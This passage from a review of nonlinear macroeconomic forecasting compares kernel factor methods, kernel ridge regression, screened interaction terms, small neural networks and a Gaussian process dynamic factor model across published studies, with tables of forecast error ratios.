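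The accuracy of the kernel filter also jumps between neighbouring horizons. For consumption, its R² is 0.747 at 8 quarters, 0.275 at 10 and 0.496 at 12. The roughly 43 forecasts at 8 quarters and 41 at 10 cover almost the same outcomes, yet the squared error nearly triples. For the 10-year Treasury rate, R² rises from 0.161 at 10 quarters to 0.566 at 12. Jat and Padha choose the kernel width separately in each window, and a change in the chosen width is a likely cause of the jumps. The small number of forecasts adds to the instability. There are 39 at 12 quarters, and if each outcome covers two years, they contain only about five separate two-year periods. Jat and Padha report no tests of statistical significance.

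Jat and Padha end the sample in early 2007 because many series changed their behaviour around the 2008 financial crisis. They say that other samples, including the full one from 1959 to 2023, gave qualitatively similar results, but they do not print them. The printed forecasts begin in the mid-1990s, so they cover a calm period with one mild recession. Because the test leaves out both the financial crisis and the pandemic, it cannot show how badly an RBF forecast does in unfamiliar conditions.

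### The test of kernel partial least squares

No one seems to have independently replicated either of these tests. Jat and Padha's main comparison in effect tests one-component kernel partial least squares (PLS), but the only test under that name is Hoxha's bachelor's thesis. The thesis deserves less weight than the other studies, although it is unusually informative because it reports results at every kernel width.

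Hoxha forecast US inflation with 132 monthly series from 1960 to 2003. The target was average inflation over the next h months minus inflation in the latest month. He used an expanding window and compared each method with an autoregression. Both kinds of principal components used ten factors, and kernel PLS used one. For each kernel he tried five widths and reported the one with the lowest forecast error, so he chose the widths with hindsight. The table gives the MSPE ratios for 1970 to 2003:

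| Method | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear principal components | 0.986 | 0.698 | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Linear PLS | 1.020 | 0.680 | 0.631 | 0.567 |
| Kernel principal components, quadratic | 0.953 | 0.648 | 0.647 | 0.640 |
| Kernel principal components, RBF | 0.949 | 0.666 | 0.650 | 0.639 |
| Kernel PLS, quadratic | 0.974 | 0.831 | 0.955 | 0.642 |
| Kernel PLS, RBF | 0.979 | 0.826 | 0.955 | 0.640 |

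Kernel PLS forecast poorly at 6 and 12 months, but this was not a fair test of the method. Hoxha built the factor from its covariance with the target in the same month, not h months later, and he acknowledges that this probably hurt the longer forecasts. He believed that kernel PLS required this timing, but it does not, because the forecaster can compute the factor for the latest month separately. Nonlinearity was not the problem, because the results were just as poor with the widest RBF kernel, which is almost linear.

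Kernel principal components look better, with errors 2% to 7% below those of linear components. Most of this gain cannot come from nonlinearity either. At the widest setting, where the components should be almost linear, the RBF ratios are 0.957, 0.666, 0.650 and 0.639, and the quadratic ratios are within 0.002 of them. Since the two kernels agree so closely, they have presumably reached the linear limit. Both are still clearly better than Hoxha's own linear components, so something else must differ between his two computations. The best choice of kernel and width reduces the error relative to these nearly linear results by less than 1% at 1, 12 and 24 months and by 2.7% at six months.

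Hoxha concludes that kernel methods are highly unstable, but his results support this mainly for the quadratic kernel. At that kernel's narrowest setting, six-month forecasts from kernel principal components had a ratio of 1.09 for 1970 to 2000. When he extended the forecasts to 2003, the ratio rose to 26.2, so a few of the later forecasts must have been extremely inaccurate. With the RBF kernel, the ratio for the whole period stayed between 0.666 and 0.682 across all five widths.

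He also tested the best nonlinear method against the best linear one in seven overlapping periods. At six months, the nonlinear method was significantly better at the 10% level in five of them. At 12 months, the two did not differ significantly in any period. These tests are biased towards the nonlinear method, because he picked the best method of each type after seeing the errors, from eight nonlinear methods but only four linear ones.

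### Why the results for kernel principal components differ

Kutateladze found that kernel principal components usually beat linear ones. In Jat and Padha's test, they were the best of seven methods in only 3% of cases, but this figure exaggerates the conflict between the studies because kernel components can beat linear ones without ranking first. Judged by Jat and Padha's R² values for the 15 distinct series, kernel components beat linear ones in 67 of 120 cases, including 16 of 45 at horizons of one to three quarters and 51 of 75 at longer horizons. Both studies therefore find that kernel components do better at longer horizons, but they disagree about the first three quarters.

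Kernel factors sometimes forecast much worse than linear ones. For the S&P 500 one quarter ahead, kernel principal components have an R² of −0.064 and linear ones 0.388, so the kernel forecast's squared error is 74% higher. In Kutateladze's main results, by contrast, the RBF kernel's squared error is at most 6% higher than the benchmark's at any horizon.

The difference in frequency does not explain this well. At a horizon of three months, or one quarter, Kutateladze's RBF factors beat linear ones for seven of eight targets, though by less than 1% on average. The windows also contain similar numbers of observations, about 100 to 120. But the monthly windows cover ten years or less, while the quarterly ones cover thirty, so the quarterly factors have to describe an economy that changed much more within each window.

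Lags of the target probably matter more. Kutateladze includes them with both kinds of factors, so the two sets of forecasts have much in common whatever the factors add. Without lags, the factors alone have to track the level of targets as persistent as Jat and Padha's, and any weakness in the factors fully affects the forecasts. This can explain why the differences are so large in the quarterly test, but not why the kernel factors do worse.

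The number of factors may account for some of the losses. Jat and Padha choose it by the eigenvalue ratio criterion, which can easily select a single component and so miss a nonlinear signal in the second or third. Kutateladze's two versions suggest that the exact limit is not decisive, since kernel factors kept an advantage with at most three. The squared factors of PC² provide indirect evidence that the quarterly models were small. They beat linear principal components for 8 of 15 series one quarter ahead, and their errors never exploded as they did in the monthly test.

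The kernel width is the most likely reason for the direction of the losses. Kutateladze's method can produce nearly linear factors, and his ratios close to one at short horizons suggest that it often did. Jat and Padha's grid probably contains no nearly linear kernel and many kernels so narrow that they would give an R² of about zero. Their kernel principal components did give an R² near zero for exports at one to three quarters (0.027, 0.033 and 0.033) and for the S&P 500 at one to four. For the GDP deflator, the R² was −0.032, 0.247 and −0.021 at one, two and three quarters, which suggests that the chosen width was also unstable.

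No study varies one of these features while holding the others fixed, so their separate effects remain uncertain. One could repeat the quarterly test with lags of the target in every regression and a nearly linear kernel on the grid to see whether the short-horizon losses disappear.

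## Kernel ridge regression and other nonlinear methods compared

Kernel ridge regression keeps every direction of K and shrinks the weak ones, so it can use a signal that lies outside the leading components. Tests that compare kernel factors only with linear factors omit this alternative, so they do not show whether a forecaster needs factors. They also do not show how much of any gain comes from nonlinearity, because a kernel method usually also differs from its benchmark in shrinkage and tuning.

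### Simulations in which the truth is known

Exterkate and colleagues generated artificial panels from two independent normal factors, f₁ and f₂. Each panel had 100 predictors, all noisy mixtures of the factors, and 120 periods for estimation. The target followed one of four rules, plus noise:

- linear: f₁ + f₂
- squared: f₁ + f₂ + 2(f₁² + f₂²)
- cross-product: f₁ + f₂ + 4f₁f₂
- smooth transition: (2 + f₂)/(1 + exp(−10f₁)), which is close to 2 + f₂ when f₁ is positive and close to zero when it is negative

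They set the share of variance explained by the factors to 40% or 80%, separately for the predictors and the target, and made 5,000 forecasts for each combination. The table gives the mean squared error divided by the target's variance when the factors explain 40% of the predictors' variance and 80% of the target's. A forecaster who knew the factors and the rule linking them to the target would score about 0.20.

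| Method | Linear | Squared | Cross-product | Smooth transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear principal components | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| PC² (squared factors added) | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| SPC (squared predictors added) | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Linear ridge | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Kernel ridge, quadratic | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Kernel ridge, RBF | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

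When the true relationship is linear, the RBF kernel's squared error is only 3% to 9% higher than that of linear principal components across the four combinations of signal strength. Linear ridge regression has about the same error, so most of the increase comes from using ridge regression instead of a few components, and hardly any from the nonlinear kernel.

The quadratic kernel is far better than linear methods when the true relationship is quadratic, and the forecaster doesn't have to know in advance which products of predictors matter. The RBF kernel captures much of the same curvature, but less efficiently, because it also spreads its weight over many other functions. It performs best only under the smooth transition rule, which no low-degree polynomial fits well.

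These gains depend on a strong signal. If the factors explain 40% of the target instead of 80%, the RBF kernel's advantage over linear components under the smooth transition rule falls from 18% to 3%. With only 120 periods and a noisy target, the shape of the relationship is hard to estimate.

In the squared and cross-product rules, the linear terms f₁ + f₂ have a variance of 2 and the nonlinear terms a variance of 16, so a linear method cannot capture eight-ninths of the predictable variation. Few economists would expect industrial production to be that nonlinear. The simulated periods are also independent of one another, and the predictors include no lags of the target alongside the factors.

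### Four measures of US economic activity

For real data, Exterkate and colleagues had to add lags of the target. A penalty on the lag coefficients would bias them towards zero, and these are few and important, so the penalty applies only to the kernel part of the equation:

yₜ₊ₕ = α'Wₜ + w'φ(xₜ) + εₜ₊ₕ

As before, Wₜ holds a constant and the lags. The forecaster finds the T weights a on past periods and the coefficients α together, from

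(K + λI)a + Wα = y and W'a = 0

The second condition makes the residuals uncorrelated with the lags, as in least squares. The forecast for a new period is α'W* + k*'a, where k* again holds the new period's similarities to the old periods.

The starting value for the RBF kernel's penalty is λ₀ = (1 − R²)/R², where R² comes from a regression of the target on four linear principal components, so a noisier target gets a larger penalty. The grid combines five penalties, from λ₀/8 to 2λ₀, with five kernel widths, giving 25 combinations. In a 2011 version of the paper, Exterkate and colleagues fixed the RBF width at σ = 10 and searched over 45 penalties, because many pairs of λ and σ gave nearly the same forecasts. The width may therefore matter less in kernel ridge regression than for kernel factors, since the penalty can compensate for a poorly chosen width.

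The data were 132 monthly series from January 1959 to January 2010. Exterkate and colleagues used rolling windows of 120 months and forecast the growth of industrial production, personal income, manufacturing and trade sales, and employment from 1970 onwards. The main benchmark was a linear diffusion index forecast with up to four factors. The table gives squared errors divided by the variance of the target:

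| Target and method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production, linear components | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Production, linear ridge | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Production, RBF kernel ridge | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Income, linear components | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Income, linear ridge | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Income, RBF kernel ridge | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
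| Sales, linear components | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Sales, linear ridge | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Sales, RBF kernel ridge | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Employment, linear components | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Employment, linear ridge | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Employment, RBF kernel ridge | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

RBF kernel ridge regression was more accurate than an autoregression, a random walk and three other simple benchmarks in all 16 cases. It was more accurate than linear principal components in only five, three of them for industrial production. For employment, its squared error was 16% to 34% higher than that of principal components. Excluding employment, the two methods were about equally accurate on average at every horizon.

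Exterkate and colleagues conclude that kernel ridge regression does better unless principal components do very well. This is a fair summary of the results, but to use it to choose a method, a forecaster needs to know in advance which series principal components will predict well.

The comparison with linear ridge regression is more informative about nonlinearity, because both methods shrink all directions and use the same tuning procedure. The RBF kernel had a lower error than linear ridge in 13 of 16 cases. Averaged over the four targets, it reduced the squared error by 4% at one month, 5% at three months, and 1% or less at six and 12 months. So nonlinearity helped a little, mostly at short horizons. Kutateladze's kernel factors, by contrast, gave almost no gain at one month and larger gains at longer horizons.

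### Extracting factors or shrinking every direction

None of the studies discussed here runs kernel principal components and kernel ridge regression on the same data, but Exterkate and colleagues compare extraction and shrinkage for two simpler sets of features.

Linear principal components had a lower error than linear ridge regression in 10 of 16 cases and a higher error in four. But with quadratic features, kernel ridge regression was more accurate than SPC in 12 of 16 cases, and its squared error was 6% lower on average. The two methods don't use quite the same features, however, because SPC lacks the cross-products.

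A plausible reason is that the leading linear components of a macroeconomic panel contain most of the useful information, so dropping the others removes mainly noise. Adding squared variables can push useful directions out of the components that are kept, but ridge regression still gives those directions some weight.

An RBF kernel lies between these cases. Kutateladze's RBF factors had a squared error about 4% below that of linear factors at 12 months, averaged over eight targets. The corresponding average for RBF kernel ridge was 4% above, or 1% below when employment is excluded. This is only weak evidence that extraction is better, because the targets, sample periods and benchmark specifications differ.

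Shrinkage has a clearer advantage in avoiding extreme forecasts. Exterkate and colleagues replaced any forecast more than five standard deviations from the window's mean with the mean itself. They replaced up to 2.8% of SPC forecasts and 1.7% of PC² forecasts, but almost no kernel forecasts. The exception was personal income at 12 months, where they replaced 0.9% of the forecasts from each of the quadratic and RBF kernels. All the errors in the table were calculated after this correction, which mainly helps the nonlinear competitors.

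### Whether kernel ridge adds information

A method can be less accurate than another and still improve an average of the two. To check this, Exterkate and colleagues estimated the weight a in

yₜ₊ₕ = a·ŷ(kernel) + (1 − a)·ŷ(linear components) + error

The RBF kernel's weight was between 0.32 and 0.62 for production, income and sales, and significantly above zero at every horizon. For employment, it was 0.25 or less and significant only at the one-month horizon. PC², SPC and two regime-switching factor models usually had weights indistinguishable from zero.

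Linear ridge regression also received a significant weight in 11 of 16 cases, compared with 13 for the RBF kernel. Most of the extra information therefore seems to come from a different form of shrinkage, as with the factor kernel of Carriero and colleagues, which is linear in the factors.

Adding the three kernel forecasts (linear, quadratic and RBF) to a simple average of ten others also reduced the error for every target and horizon. For production at 12 months, the ratio fell from 0.66 to 0.60. But the ten included a random walk whose squared error was often well above the variance of the target, so adding any three reasonable forecasts might have improved the average by reducing the random walk's weight.

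Charts of errors over ten-year periods show that the 2008–09 crisis hurt the kernel forecasts least. All methods explained a smaller share of the variation in calm decades, and this share fluctuated more for kernel ridge than for principal components. Exterkate and colleagues infer that kernel forecasts are most valuable in turbulent times. A forecaster in a calm decade should therefore expect less from them than the full-sample averages suggest.

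### Holding everything but nonlinearity fixed

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues designed their test to separate the effect of nonlinearity from the effects of the amount of data, the type of shrinkage, the tuning method and the loss function. They ran 46 models on FRED-MD, many of which differ in only one of these respects. They forecast industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts and the gap between long and short interest rates 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months ahead. The forecasts run from 1980 to 2017 and use an expanding window.

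They then regressed the R² of each forecast on indicators for the model's features and a separate constant for each combination of target, horizon and date. The constants control for how hard each outcome was for all the models to predict. The coefficient on nonlinearity is the average improvement in R² from making a model nonlinear while keeping its other features.

Nonlinearity raised R² for most targets and horizons, by up to 23 percentage points, and the gains generally grew with the horizon. Replacing principal components with ridge regression, the lasso or a mixture of the two did not help on average. The choice of tuning method mattered much less, although validating on only the last 25% of the sample did worse than five-fold cross-validation, especially in recessions.

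Unlike Exterkate and colleagues' method, their nonlinear factor models first extract linear principal components and then apply an RBF kernel, or a random forest (an average of many decision trees), to these factors and the lags of the target. The nonlinearity is in the forecasting equation, where Giovannelli had found nothing useful with a neural network.

The kernel version also has a ridge penalty, which the ordinary factor model lacks. The closest linear comparison is therefore ridge regression on factors and lags, also tuned by five-fold cross-validation. The table gives the kernel model's squared error divided by that of this linear model, calculated from their results for four of the targets:

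| Target | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| Unemployment | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Consumer prices | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Housing starts | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

The gains in forecasting unemployment and housing starts nine or more months ahead are much larger than any Exterkate and colleagues found. The kernel usually made forecasts of consumer prices worse.

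A forecaster may not need the panel to get such gains. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also applied the kernel to the target's own lags alone. At 12 months, the squared errors relative to a plain autoregression were:

| Target | Linear ridge, lags and factors | Kernel, lags only | Kernel, lags and factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Unemployment | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
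| Consumer prices | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Housing starts | 1.13 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

For industrial production, applying the kernel to lags alone produces the whole gain, and for consumer prices, adding the factors removes most of it. Only the forecasts of unemployment and housing starts improve when the kernel is combined with the panel. A test of nonlinear factors should therefore include a nonlinear autoregression among its benchmarks, which the tests by Kutateladze and by Jat and Padha did not.

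### Recessions, uncertainty and calm periods

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report that nonlinearity helps in both recessions and expansions, and more in expansions. One reason may be that the kernel factor model forecast poorly in recessions at short horizons. Its squared error for unemployment in recessions was 77% higher than the ordinary linear factor model's one month ahead and 79% higher three months ahead. For industrial production, it was 63% and 47% higher. Over the whole sample, the two models were about equally accurate for unemployment at these horizons, so the kernel model must have been more accurate than the linear one outside recessions.

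This is consistent with how RBF forecasts tend to move towards a constant in unfamiliar conditions, when a linear forecast would fall with the factors. At 9 and 12 months, the kernel model was slightly more accurate than the linear one in recessions for both targets.

A separate regression, limited to horizons of nine months or more, relates the gain from nonlinearity to conditions at the time of the forecast. For models that use the panel, the gain in R² is 13 percentage points when conditions are average and rises by 35 points for each standard deviation increase in macroeconomic uncertainty. Gains are also larger when financial conditions are tight or house prices are falling.

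A straight-line prediction from these numbers is that nonlinearity lowers R² by about 21 points when uncertainty is one standard deviation below average and everything else is average. This loss was not measured directly. The measure of R² also exaggerates the difference between calm and turbulent months, because it divides every squared error by the same long-run average. Errors are larger in turbulent months, so the same proportional improvement raises R² more. Even so, the average gain of 13 points is a poor guide to calm periods. In the last 20 years of the sample, uncertainty mattered less and financial conditions more.

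### Choosing squares and interactions one by one

The kernel trick includes all products of the predictors but cannot select among them. Raviv and van Dijk (2014), in *Forecasting with Many Predictors*, computed the products explicitly so that they could discard most of them. From 126 monthly US series they formed 126 squares and 7,875 pairwise interactions, or 8,127 columns with the original series. Each rolling window covered 120 months.

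For every column, they ran a separate regression of the future target on that column and lags of the target. If the column was an interaction, they also included the two original series, to test whether the interaction added predictive power beyond them. They kept the columns with the smallest p-values, using a cut-off designed to limit the expected share of false discoveries among the columns kept. With over 8,000 tests, an ordinary 5% cut-off would let through about 400 useless columns. They then ran ridge regression on the remaining columns and chose the penalty by its performance over the following 36 months, before making any of the forecasts used in the evaluation.

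The targets were the same four activity series that Exterkate and colleagues used, with forecasts from May 1974 to September 2009. The table compares the squared error of the full set of candidates with that of the original series alone, after the same screening and ridge steps:

| Target | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
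| Manufacturing and trade sales | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Industrial production | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Employment | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

The gains for employment look impressive because the linear version was so poor. One and three months ahead, it forecast worse than assuming no change in the growth rate. Even with interactions, the three-month forecast was worse than both the no-change forecast and ordinary principal components.

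Adding only the squares gave smaller but steadier gains, lowering the error in all 16 cases, usually by 1% to 4%. The version with squares had a lower error than the best of three benchmarks (an autoregression, principal components and SPC) in 10 cases, and the version with interactions did in nine. The linear version did in seven and tied in one, so screening and ridge regression account for much of the success.

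Selecting which nonlinear terms to include probably matters. In Exterkate and colleagues' test, a quadratic kernel with every square and cross-product had a higher error than linear ridge regression in 10 of 16 cases and a lower error in four. The two studies used the same targets, horizons and window length, but their tuning and sample periods differed. A few products may well help to forecast activity, but a kernel that must also include thousands of useless ones can lose the benefit. The studies do not independently confirm that nonlinearity helps, because van Dijk co-wrote both and their data largely overlap.

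At 12 months, the screened forecasts were more accurate than principal components until the late 1990s, but around 2000 they became less accurate for all four targets. Adding interactions still tended to improve the screened forecasts, so nonlinearity alone doesn't explain their relative decline.

### Neural networks one month ahead

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, found little benefit from nonlinearity. They used 130 US series beginning in 1960 to forecast the change in the unemployment rate one month ahead. They forecast percentiles of that change, such as the level it should exceed only 5% of the time, rather than a single number. They measured error with the pinball loss, which penalises misses above and below the forecast in proportions that depend on the percentile.

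Their models ranged from a linear regression to neural networks with two hidden layers, all with a ridge penalty. They chose the penalty and the networks' design based on forecasts for 1980 to 1999, then fixed these choices and tested the models on data from 2000 onwards. This is stricter than choosing settings and judging forecasts on the same years.

Complexity was measured by how much the fitted values vary within the estimation sample, relative to a model with no penalty, so that models of different designs could be compared. Zero means a constant forecast and one means no shrinkage. For most percentiles, the best values were between 0.1 and 0.3, so the best models used only a small part of the variation they could have fitted.

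With the settings chosen on the earlier data, the neural network reduced the loss for the 90th percentile by 25% in the test period, relative to the historical percentile. The linear model reduced it by 22%. For the 95th percentile, the neural network reduced the loss by 17% and the linear model by 28%. The standard errors are too large to show which method is better. At the median, both reduced the loss by only about 5% to 7%.

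Without shrinkage, the neural network's loss at the median was 50% higher than that of the historical median, while the linear model's was 13% higher. Shrinkage therefore mattered much more than the choice between a linear and a nonlinear model. The neural network also had no clear advantage in the 1980–1999 data, which include neither the financial crisis nor the pandemic.

The forecast horizon and the size of the neural networks help reconcile these results with those of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues. The main comparison is at a one-month horizon, where the kernel factor model in the earlier study also gained almost nothing for unemployment. When Goulet Coulombe and colleagues replaced their kernel and random forest with neural networks and boosted trees, they again found the largest gains at 9, 12 and 24 months. Chi and colleagues also tried only very small networks, with at most eight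 units in each hidden layer.

### Nonlinear links from factors to series

Instead of making the factors nonlinear functions of the predictors, Chernis, Mumtaz and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model*, make each series a nonlinear function of a few unobserved factors:

xᵢₜ = gᵢ(fₜ) + vᵢₜ

The factors follow a linear vector autoregression, in which each factor depends on past values of all the factors. The forecaster projects the factors forward and then uses the functions gᵢ to turn them into forecasts of the series.

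This allows one factor to affect different series in different ways. In a deep recession, for example, a factor for economic activity may keep falling after the central bank's interest rate has reached zero. A linear model would predict a negative interest rate, but a curve that flattens out can fit both series.

Chernis and colleagues do not specify the shape of gᵢ. They give it a Gaussian process prior, which treats the values of the function in different periods as jointly normal, with covariances given by a kernel. Their main kernel is an RBF kernel with a separate width for each factor, so periods with similar factors should have similar values of gᵢ. If the factors were known, the estimate of gᵢ in the sample periods would be

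Kᵢ(Kᵢ + rᵢI)⁻¹xᵢ

where Kᵢ is the kernel matrix of the factors, xᵢ holds the series and rᵢ is the variance of vᵢₜ. This is kernel ridge regression with the noise variance as the penalty. The difficulty is that the factors are not known, so each change in them changes the kernel matrix. Chernis and colleagues estimate the factors and functions together by simulation, with an approximation that makes the computation manageable. They also offer a cheaper kernel that adds a separate function for each factor but does not let the factors interact.

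On FRED-QD, the model forecast better than linear dynamic factor models and needed fewer factors. Some of the improvement came from better forecasts of real activity during the pandemic and of the federal funds rate when it was near zero. Linear models have obvious trouble in both situations, so the overall gain is weak evidence that the model forecasts better in ordinary years.

Other researchers obtain nonlinear factors with autoencoders, neural networks that compress the panel into a few numbers and then try to reconstruct it. Chernis and colleagues contrast their approach with these methods and with two-step procedures, in which the forecaster extracts the factors and then treats them as known. Joint estimation carries the uncertainty about the factors into the forecast, which matters most when the forecaster wants a range of outcomes. Chernis and colleagues also cite a 2025 model by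 Clark and co-authors that adds nonlinear factors, built from regression trees, to a vector autoregression of observed series.
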